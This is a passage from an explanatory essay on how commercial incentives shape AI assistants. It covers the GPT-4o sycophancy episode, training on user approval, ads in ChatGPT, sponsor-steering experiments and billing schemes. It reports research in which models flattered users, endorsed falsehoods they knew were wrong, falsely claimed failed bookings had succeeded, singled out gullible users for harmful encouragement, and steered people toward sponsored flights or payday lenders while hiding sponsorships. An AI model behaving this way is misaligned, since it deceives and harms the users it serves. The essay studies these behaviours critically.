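If approval makes up 25 percent of the total score, the candid reply beats the flattering one by 0.75 to 0.675. If a second change that also favours agreeable replies takes another 25 percent from the main reward, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The flattering reply starts to win when the two changes together make up more than 40 percent of the score, so a developer who tested each change separately would see no problem.

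OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

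OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time. In it, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second account, the company promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

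### Why approval differs from benefit

A thumbs-up records what a user thinks just after reading an answer. Agreeing with her when she is right is honest and likely to please her, but agreement may also please her when she is wrong, while a correction may earn a thumbs-down. The harm from bad advice comes later, perhaps after she has quit her job to start a business, and she may never connect it with the conversation. Because that harm isn't in the data, training makes the agreeable answer more likely.

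The gap is probably widest for people who are badly mistaken or in distress. Someone who believes his family is plotting against him may be grateful to a chatbot that agrees and angry at one that doesn't.

An average approval rating can hide the users who are harmed. Suppose 1,000 people try a new version of the chatbot. Its compliments do 950 of them no harm, but lead the other 50 to make a bad decision. If all 1,000 enjoy the compliments and click thumbs-up, the company sees perfect approval. If the 50 also come back more often because the chatbot takes their side, the company's usage figures improve too.

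In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which replies would get a "love" reaction. It gave high scores to warm, encouraging messages but was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the researchers thought it was probably useful only for tone and style. Many of the highest-scoring replies were friendly farewells, unlike the clingy ones on some companion apps. Training on approval therefore doesn't always make a chatbot try to keep people talking, because the effect depends on what people reward.

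### How much usage figures mattered

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about these events. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company tested several versions of the update and called the winner HH internally. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

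The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, but the Times reports that "performance metrics won out over vibes". Return visits were among the figures that favoured HH, according to the Times. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, since OpenAI says it looks at usage patterns as well as ratings in its A/B tests. The Times doesn't show that OpenAI would have held HH back if people had liked it just as much but returned no more often.

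The withdrawal also solved less than it seemed to. OpenAI said it had returned to a more balanced version, but that version was the March update, known as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that update's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

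The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't measure the effect of the April update, since HH was available for only a few days. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so some would have had a crisis while using it whatever it said. But in some reported conversations the chatbot made things worse, such as when it discouraged a suicidal teenager from telling his family.

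OpenAI responded to the wider criticism by saying that it doesn't try to hold people's attention. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for. It also said it tracks how regularly people come back, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

OpenAI's claim about time spent is plausible, because longer conversations cost the company more in computing. Return visits are a better measure than minutes because people go back to a tool that works, but people also go back to someone who flatters them, and HH did well on this measure. OpenAI can therefore be telling the truth about time spent and still have an incentive to make ChatGPT too agreeable.

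In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and was better at recognising distress. Some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily active users by the end of the year. The Times doesn't report that OpenAI made the model more sycophantic to reach this goal, but the goal shows that managers, at least, thought a safer chatbot was bad for business.

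### An experiment in which models chose their targets

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown how much further this kind of training could go. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, starting from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings:

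- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage it.
- When a flight or ticket booking failed, the model learned to say that it had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the risks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held.

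At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour in their ratings. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having some users reward harmful encouragement and others reward good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their habits, while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice.

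Suppose 20 of 1,000 users reward harmful encouragement and the rest reward good advice, with each thumbs-up counting as 1 and each thumbs-down as −1. Giving everyone good advice scores 980 − 20 = 960, and giving everyone harmful encouragement scores −960. Giving harmful encouragement only to the 20 and good advice to everyone else scores 1,000, the maximum. The company would see approval rise from 98 to 100 percent, which looks like a small improvement.

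A firm that sorts customers by expected profit does something similar. DraftKings reportedly ranked casino players by how much more they would lose if they got a bonus. But somebody had to build that ranking and decide how to use it, so employees could object and a court can ask for the documents. In the experiment, the model learned to identify susceptible users and to treat them differently at the same time, without anyone drawing up a list. It was also trained to win approval rather than money, so the users it singled out because their approval was easy to win wouldn't necessarily be the most profitable. The two groups would overlap if people who approve of a chatbot are more likely to keep paying for it.

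The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped more. But in the booking setting, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the harmful model's scores were indistinguishable from the original's.

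The study used no real users, and the researchers made the two groups easy to tell apart by describing some users as gullible and others as independent. The result held when they removed the explicit hint about gullibility, and larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. All of these models are weak by current standards, and today's companies use different training methods and more safeguards, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often chatbots behave this way now. But it shows that a company can't rule out such behaviour by testing how a model treats the average user.

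### What agreeable advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a common kind of sycophancy, telling people that they behaved well. They tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. They endorsed 47 percent of actions that involved things like deception or breaking the law. The best-known result, that AI affirms users 49 percent more often than people do, seems to be the average of these three figures. If so, the 48 and 49 percent differences are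 in percentage points, and the models endorsed about 87 percent of the actions in ordinary requests.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them. The table compares people who got support with those who got criticism.

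| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

In letters to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read support. People still rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13 percent more willing to use the same adviser again. Knowing that a reply came from an AI made people trust it less, but the reply influenced them just as much, so labelling replies as AI-written is unlikely to protect them.

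These experiments compared advice that agreed with participants to advice that disapproved, and had no group without advice. They therefore can't show whether talking to a typical chatbot leaves people less willing to apologise than thinking the matter over alone. Some participants in the third experiment may also have been right about their conflict, in which case support was good advice. The harm is clearer in the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had already judged who was at fault.

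### Whether users want ever more agreement

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who got no advice, and its results are more reassuring. About 1,500 Americans made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning and then, in some cases, talked with a chatbot for about three minutes.

The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 percent of its arguments supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about a fifth closer together than they did without a chat. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to push users further apart. It seems that even slanted advice contained enough facts and counterarguments to be useful. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of supporting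 arguments rose to 77 percent and the benefit almost disappeared.

Users found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that difference could be due to chance.

This is consistent with the finding that people prefer a supportive adviser to a critical one, since they may like a chatbot that mostly agrees with them but dislike one that overdoes it. A company that follows their preferences would then stop well short of the most sycophantic model it could build, but its model could still agree with them more than is good for them. The subject probably matters too, because being wrong about an investment hurts less than being wrong about how you treated your sister.

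The reaction to HH roughly fits this pattern. People in the A/B test liked it, but after the release many users complained about the flattery. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Ridicule gave OpenAI a reason to act quickly that it might not have had if the flattery had been harder to spot.

### Whether the problem has shrunk

OpenAI has since trained directly against sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that the system card for GPT-5, its published safety report, describes a reward signal aimed at the problem. But measurements across the industry show little overall progress. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and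 this imbalance showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

Individual companies' records are mixed. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, a worse 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, so the newest generation tested was no better than the oldest. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that scores in Anthropic's own audits improved slightly, from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

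Models endorse a user's wrong claim much more often when the user keeps arguing. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who was wrong, never gave in and made a new argument each time. Half of the 200 conversations began with a factual error and half with a stereotype. The table shows how often each model had endorsed the user's claim after 5 and 25 replies.

| | Factual error, 5 replies | Factual error, 25 replies | Stereotype, 5 replies | Stereotype, 25 replies |
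|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for factual errors include the 2 to 8 percent of conversations in which the model didn't give the correct answer even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, although a human checker agreed with 88 percent of a sample of its verdicts. Few people would argue about a fact for 25 rounds, so the results after 5 replies are probably more relevant to ordinary use.

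In most of these failures, the model had the correct information. When one user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal. It gave in on its twelfth reply, even though its written reasoning had described agreeing as a lie. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the analysed replies in which the model gave in. Making models more knowledgeable may therefore do little to stop them from telling users what they want to hear.

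Sycophancy seems less common in real conversations on average, but not on every subject. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study that used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9 percent of these conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Users can rarely check advice on these two subjects, so they are unlikely to give a thumbs-down to a pleasant but wrong answer.

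## General assistants paid by advertisers, by the token or by subscription

Advertisers pay OpenAI to reach people on ChatGPT's cheapest plans, subscribers pay a monthly fee, and software developers pay by the token to use the models behind ChatGPT. The company's gain from an answer depends on who is paying, even when the question and the model are the same.

### Ads in ChatGPT and its competitors

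In January 2026, before it showed any ads, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that ads would be labelled and separate from the answers, and would not influence them. It also said it would keep conversations private from advertisers, always offer a way to avoid ads, and not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

The first ads in ChatGPT appeared in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs 8 dollars a month. More expensive plans have no ads, and Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to. During the test, it kept ads away from users it believed to be under 18 and from topics such as health and politics.

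By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of 1 billion dollars, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about 83 million dollars a month, or 8 cents for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. The amount per person who sees ads must be higher, but a Go subscription brings in about as much as the ads for 100 average users.

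In April, OpenAI expected to earn 2.5 billion dollars from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. Even if it had earned 83 million a month from February through August, it would have needed almost six times as much in each of the last four months of the year to reach that target. Being so far behind gives OpenAI a reason to find more places for ads. In October it introduced a visual format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026)).

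In most campaigns, advertisers now either pay for each click or aim for an outcome such as a sale. Suppose someone asks what to do about a slow laptop. One answer explains how to free up memory, and another suggests that it may be time for a new laptop. If a click on a laptop ad earns the provider 1 dollar, and 1 percent of people click after the first answer but 4 percent after the second, the second answer earns 3 cents more on average. OpenAI's rule forbids preferring the second answer for that reason.

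Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company keeps this rule. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model works out what the user wants from the conversation and runs the auction for the ad space. OpenAI can keep the rule most easily if the model that writes the answer receives no information about that auction. Researchers could check whether the auction affects answers by asking the same questions from Free accounts with ads on and off. But if OpenAI trained its models on which answers lead to clicks, everyone's answers would change and this comparison would find no difference. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, although it collects the necessary data when it measures advertisers' sales.

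OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that people rarely dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. People can also easily trust an answer that is slightly worse than it should be. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most participants didn't notice that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored books.

Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks whether paid influence might extend beyond shopping to politics, with a model slanting its answer to a political question towards a party that had paid its provider. OpenAI's current rules bar ads from influencing answers or appearing near political topics, but the company could change those rules.

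In May 2025, Google began showing desktop users ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Ji, Xu and Feng's *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google chooses these ads using both the question and the generated answer, and that Microsoft uses signals from conversations to make ads in its Copilot assistant more relevant. Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps, so it can profit from a conversation that contains no ads. A rule that ads must not influence answers wouldn't limit this. Because it uses this data, Meta has an incentive to get people to reveal more about themselves.

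Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads and product placement, but did not rule out changing its mind. The promise removes the conflict of interest that advertising creates. Anthropic still charges by subscription and by the token, and both create other conflicts.

### What models do when told to favour sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when a company asks its model to favour sponsors. They had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that encouraged but didn't require them to prioritise certain airlines. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

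Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 percent. These exact rates are probably out of date, because newer models have replaced these ones and the differences between models suggest that training matters a great deal.

The models treated users differently depending on how rich they seemed. On average they recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49 percent of those who seemed disadvantaged. To study this more closely, Wu and colleagues told the models the user's wealth and the size of the commission, then fitted the equation

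P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ).

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns the total into a probability. α measures the model's general tendency to recommend sponsors, β is the weight it gives to the cost to the user, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. An extra 700 dollars is 70 percent of a user's wealth if they have 1,000 dollars, and 0.35 percent if they have 200,000.

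Most models responded to the user's wealth, and fewer responded to the commission. They behaved more like employees who follow a vague instruction until doing so would obviously hurt someone than like salespeople trying to maximise profit. This is mildly reassuring, but a company could presumably train a model to give commissions more weight.

Some models recommended the more expensive flight even when the user had only enough money for the cheaper one. On average, this happened in 21 percent of trials.

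In another experiment, the user had already chosen an airline and asked to book. GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned on mentioned the sponsored alternative more than 90 percent of the time. Across all models, the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight left out its price 21 percent of the time and the sponsorship 65 percent of the time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves, so a regulator that looked only for lies would have missed the problem.

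A single score for steering can mislead, as Claude Opus 4.5's results show. The model was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight, and it almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted. But when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95 percent of the time.

### Asking for a comparison table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten open models that anyone can download and two from OpenAI. The OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also in the original study and are now old. The paper then tested adding a short request to the user's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

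| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request, which takes no more than thirty tokens, almost eliminated the effect and worked better than anything the booking company tried on the user's behalf. When the company's instructions told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, the model still recommended the sponsored flight 26 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues had found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often did so more than 90 percent of the time after the same kind of instruction.

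But the table itself may have contributed little. The request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was never the cheapest. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well on the open models. The trick helps only people who think of using it, and it would probably help less with hotels or laptops, where the cheapest option is often not the best and a model can more easily justify recommending the sponsored one.

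The most worrying result concerns payday loans, which are small, very expensive loans that borrowers repay from their next wages. When models were instructed to promote payday lenders and a user described being in financial trouble, the open models promoted them in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. In the original study, GPT-5.1 had recommended such a lender 71 percent of the time.

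Maier and colleagues conclude that a comparison table can't protect users in financial trouble, but they tested the extra requests only on flights, never with these users. They argue that someone in financial trouble is in no position to compare offers. This is plausible, but asking for a table that included ordinary credit unions might well have helped. They also counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would have counted too. They checked 30 replies and judged that such cases were rare, but 30 is too few to be confident.

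The replication also shows that such figures depend heavily on the method. A language model judged whether each reply recommended the sponsored flight, and three different judges gave rates of 47, 65 and 71 percent for the same 1,000 replies. The table request brought the rate close to zero under all three, so that effect is much more certain than the exact rate without the request.

None of these experiments tested a real product. They show that many models will favour sponsors if a company adds a sentence to their instructions asking them to. OpenAI says it doesn't give its models such instructions. Its ads appear outside the answer, so the experiments are more relevant to a travel or shopping assistant whose owner earns a commission on what it recommends.

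### Measuring steering by travel agents

Travel websites earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines, and many now offer an assistant that gives advice in ordinary sentences. Liu, Han and colleagues point out in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) that the order of recommendations may matter even more when an assistant offers only one or two options than in a long list. A website can easily measure whether its assistant increases bookings, but an increase doesn't show whether travellers are better off.

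*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to measure the effect of an assistant's sales message. The same simulated traveller considers the same trip twice, once after reading a message from an assistant told to maximise commission and once after reading a plain template with the price, the commission rate and any extras. She counts as steered if she accepts the trip only after the sales message.

A language model plays the traveller and rates how well the trip seems to fit her, how much she trusts the message, how risky the trip seems and how urgent it feels to book. A fixed rule then makes the decision. She accepts if

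(value − price) + message effect ≥ the surplus she requires.

The message effect is her budget multiplied by

0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency,

and it can't exceed 5 percent of her budget in either direction.

For example, a traveller with a budget of 2,000 dollars is considering a trip that is worth 1,950 dollars to her and costs 1,800. She requires a surplus of 200 dollars, so at 150 she would turn it down. The plain template scores 0.8 for trust and 0 for everything else, which adds 24 dollars, and she still declines. The sales message also scores 0.6 for fit and 0.2 for urgency. It adds 64 dollars, which brings the total to 214, and she accepts. (These numbers are invented, but the weights are Liu's.)

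In 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points, or 11 trips, when the model Qwen-14B played the traveller. With Llama-3.1-8B as the traveller, the increase was 3.5 points, which could have been chance, but a larger sample of 270 pairs showed a statistically significant increase of 3 points.

Liu suggests that a company could report this as the number of extra "commission-steered recommendations" per 100 sessions, but that would overstate what the method measures. Liu tested only trips that the traveller was close to accepting or rejecting, so the effect on all travellers would be smaller. More importantly, the plain template is so dry that almost any friendly description might do better, even one from an assistant that earned no commission. Comparing the sales message with one from an assistant told to help the traveller would separate the effect of the commission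 from the effect of good writing. The method also takes the recommended trip as given, so it would not detect an assistant that describes trips fairly but mentions only the profitable ones.

A travel company could avoid most of these problems by randomly changing which hotels pay the higher commission in the information its assistant receives. If the assistant recommended a hotel more often when its commission was higher and nothing else had changed, the commission would have to be the cause. The company could run this test on its real assistant without involving any customers.

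### When ads pay for people who would get nothing

Ads can also help users, because they fund the service for people who can't or won't pay. Ji and colleagues model this trade-off for a company with no competitors that chooses the quality, price and number of ads for each of its plans. Better service costs more to provide but also makes ads more valuable, for example because a better model can identify more precisely what the user wants to buy. Ads make the service less useful, either because they distort its advice or because users trust it less and tell it less.

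Without ads, the company may refuse to serve people who would pay something, because a cheap plan also attracts some customers who would otherwise have bought an expensive one. If each additional person on the cheap plan brings in $1 but costs the company $2 in lost sales of the expensive one, the company won't offer the cheap plan. Another $1.50 per person from ads makes it worthwhile.

In the model, a user's value to the company without ads depends on

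v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ),

where θ is how much she values quality, F(θ) is the share of people who value it less than she does, and f(θ) is how common people like her are. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this simplifies to 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below one half. A company that relied on subscriptions alone would then give half the population nothing useful, even if they were willing to pay. With ads, it can profitably serve some of them.

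Putting ads on a cheaper plan can let the company charge other users more for an ad-free one. Suppose a premium subscriber values the ad-free plan at 30 dollars a month, and the middle plan would leave her 10 dollars better off after paying for it. The company can charge her at most 20 dollars for premium, or she will switch. If it adds ads to the middle plan and lowers its quality, so that she would be only 6 dollars better off on it, the company can charge 24 dollars for the same premium service. In the model, when the company offers both ad-free plans and plans with some ads, some people on the plan with the most ads are better off than they would be in a world without ads, while everyone on the other plans is worse off.

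A limit on ads can therefore be better for users as a whole than either a ban or no limit. The limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, which forces the company to give premium subscribers a better deal, but still leaves enough ad revenue to fund the free service. Ji and colleagues also find that cheaper computing can lead to better service and fewer ads per user, while total ad revenue rises because each remaining ad is worth more.

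ChatGPT's plans resemble this menu, with ads on Free and on the $8 Go plan but not on Plus. But OpenAI has strong competitors, and a premium subscriber who dislikes a price increase can switch to Claude or Gemini instead of a cheaper ChatGPT plan. The paper reasonably assumes that better service makes ads more valuable, but it doesn't measure this effect. The model would be easier to believe if companies that introduced ads then raised the price of their ad-free plans more than companies without ads did.

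### When competition between platforms helps users

Zhang and colleagues' model of ads in chatbots suggested that competition favours ad-free answers, because annoyed users leave. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider a case where users can less easily tell which platform is better. In their model, each user's own assistant asks several platforms for recommendations and chooses one. Each platform can exaggerate how well its product suits the user.

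If the true value of a product is r, on a scale from 0 to 1, the platform reports r + λ(1 − r). An honest platform sets λ at 0, and one that claims every product is perfect sets it at 1. If the assistant believes what it reads, no platform gains by exaggerating less than the others, and they may all end up claiming that every product is perfect. The assistant can then only choose at random. Suppose the user's old platform offers products worth 0.7 to her, and two others offer 0.9 and 0.2. A random choice is worth 0.6 on average, so she would have been better off staying with her old platform, even though a better one was available.

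The assistant can protect her by keeping a record of how much each platform has exaggerated and subtracting this from its later claims. It learns only from products she has actually used. Zheng and colleagues prove that she does at least as well as on her old platform if the number of purchases T is at least

T ≥ nΨ/(G − δ/2ν).

Here n is the number of platforms, G is how much she would gain if all of them were honest, δ is how much a platform's exaggeration varies over time, and ν measures how random her choices are. Ψ depends on how quickly the assistant updates its records. It is close to 1 if the assistant relies only on the latest purchase and her choices are not very random.

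With G = 0.1, ν = 0.1 and constant exaggeration, 10 purchases per platform are enough, or 30 in total for three platforms. If each platform's exaggeration varies by just 0.01, the total doubles to 60. If it varies by 0.02 or more, the theorem no longer guarantees any benefit, though she may still gain. Unpredictable exaggeration is much worse than constant exaggeration, which does little harm in the long run because the assistant learns to discount it.

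Someone who buys groceries every week could reach 30 purchases within a year, but most people would need decades to book 30 long holidays. Competition should therefore protect users better on things they buy often. The model also assumes that after using a product, the user knows exactly how good it was, which isn't true of car repairs, medical treatment or financial advice.

Two further assumptions in the model are optimistic. It assumes that platforms earn more when people choose good products, but a platform paid by advertisers may earn just as much from a bad purchase. It also assumes that the user's assistant works only for her, which is uncertain if advertisers pay for it.

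Even so, the experiments had mixed results. In an artificial market, users whose assistants tracked exaggeration ended up better off than on their original platform. In a market based on Amazon data, tracking helped correct the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed on the original platform.

### Paying for tokens, time or results

Even when users pay for the assistant themselves, how they pay affects which outcome is most profitable for the company. Suppose an AI agent can fix a fault in a program quickly, using 100,000 tokens, fix it slowly, using 300,000, or give up after 20,000. Computing costs the company 6 dollars per million tokens. The table shows the company's profit in each case if it charges 10 dollars per million tokens, if the user has already paid a monthly subscription, or if it charges 2 dollars for each fault the agent fixes.

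| | Per token | Subscription | Per fault fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes it quickly | $0.40 | −$0.60 | $1.40 |
| Fixes it slowly | $1.20 | −$1.80 | $0.20 |
| Gives up | $0.08 | −$0.12 | −$0.12 |

A provider that bills per token earns more when its assistant works slowly, while one that charges a subscription profits if the assistant gives up, at least until the user cancels. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's car mechanics face the same two temptations. The quick solution is the most profitable only when payment is per fault fixed.

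Robinhood's trading agents are a current example of per-token billing, and developers who use OpenAI's models also pay by use. Customers can compare what different companies charge for the same task, which limits how much unnecessary work a company can bill for. But comparing prices is difficult when every task is different, and many models write long passages of reasoning that companies charge for but don't show in full.

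Users can't fully check the token count even when they see all the text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco et al., 2025) explains that a model's vocabulary usually allows several ways to divide the same text into tokens. The word "unhappy" could be two tokens ("un" and "happy") or three ("u", "n" and "happy"). If the model produced two and the company bills for three, the user pays 50 percent more for the same word.

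Requiring companies to report how likely the model was to produce each token would make the most implausible ways of dividing text into tokens easy to spot. The researchers proved that finding the plausible division with the most tokens is computationally hard. But a dishonest company doesn't need to find that division to overcharge users, and the researchers found a simple method that could do so without arousing suspicion. They didn't show that any company does this.

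One proposed solution is to charge by the character, since users can count characters themselves. This removes the incentive to misreport the number of tokens, but the company still has an incentive to write more than necessary, because it earns twice as much from an answer that is twice as long.

A flat subscription has the opposite problem, because it is most profitable when people pay and don't use it. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found this at three American health clubs in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006). Members with a monthly contract costing more than 70 dollars went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than 17 dollars a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass for 10 dollars a visit. Those who eventually cancelled had typically stopped going more than two months earlier. DellaVigna and Malmendier mainly attributed this behavior to people overestimating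 how often they will go in the future.

A ChatGPT Go subscriber pays 8 dollars a month. If each message costs OpenAI 1 cent to answer, it keeps 7 of those dollars when she sends 100 messages a month and loses 2 dollars when she sends 1,000, before counting ad revenue. OpenAI therefore has a reason to give heavy users shorter answers, a cheaper model or a limit on messages. Subscribers would find it much harder to notice a slight cut in the computation used on difficult questions than an explicit limit.

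As with betting assistants, a subscription has the advantage that the company earns nothing extra by changing what the user buys. But the user has to cancel when the service stops being worth the money, and many subscribers in Einav and colleagues' study were slow to do so.

How well payment by result solves these problems depends on what counts as a result. Intercom, a customer-service software company, has charged businesses 99 cents for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom can therefore charge for a conversation in which the customer gave up in frustration.

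Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations. It solves 500 problems and passes 350 to a human, and the other 150 customers give up. The business pays 99 cents for each of 650 resolutions, or $643.50, including $148.50 for the customers who gave up. Intercom would earn more if it were harder to reach a human, as long as customers gave up instead of complaining. The business might not object immediately, because a human agent would have cost it more than 99 cents per conversation.

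A stricter definition would count a problem as solved only if the customer didn't contact the company about it again within, say, two weeks. This would still wrongly count the problems of people who had given up, so the company would also need to ask a random sample of customers whether their problem had been solved. Such checks are practical for refunds and lost passwords, but much less so for advice on whether to change jobs or how to invest, where nobody may know for years whether the advice was good.

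## Financial advisers whose commissions were banned or restricted

Fund companies and insurers have often paid financial advisers a commission on each sale. Suppose a client has 50,000 pounds to invest. One fund charges 1.5 percent a year and pays the adviser a commission of 3 percent. Another holds much the same shares, charges 0.2 percent a year and pays no commission. The adviser earns 1,500 pounds if the client buys the first fund, which costs the client 650 pounds a year more than the second.

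Britain banned these commissions for most investment advice at the end of 2012. American courts and regulators have mostly left commissions legal and argued over how far the people who earn them must put clients first.

### Whether advice follows the commission

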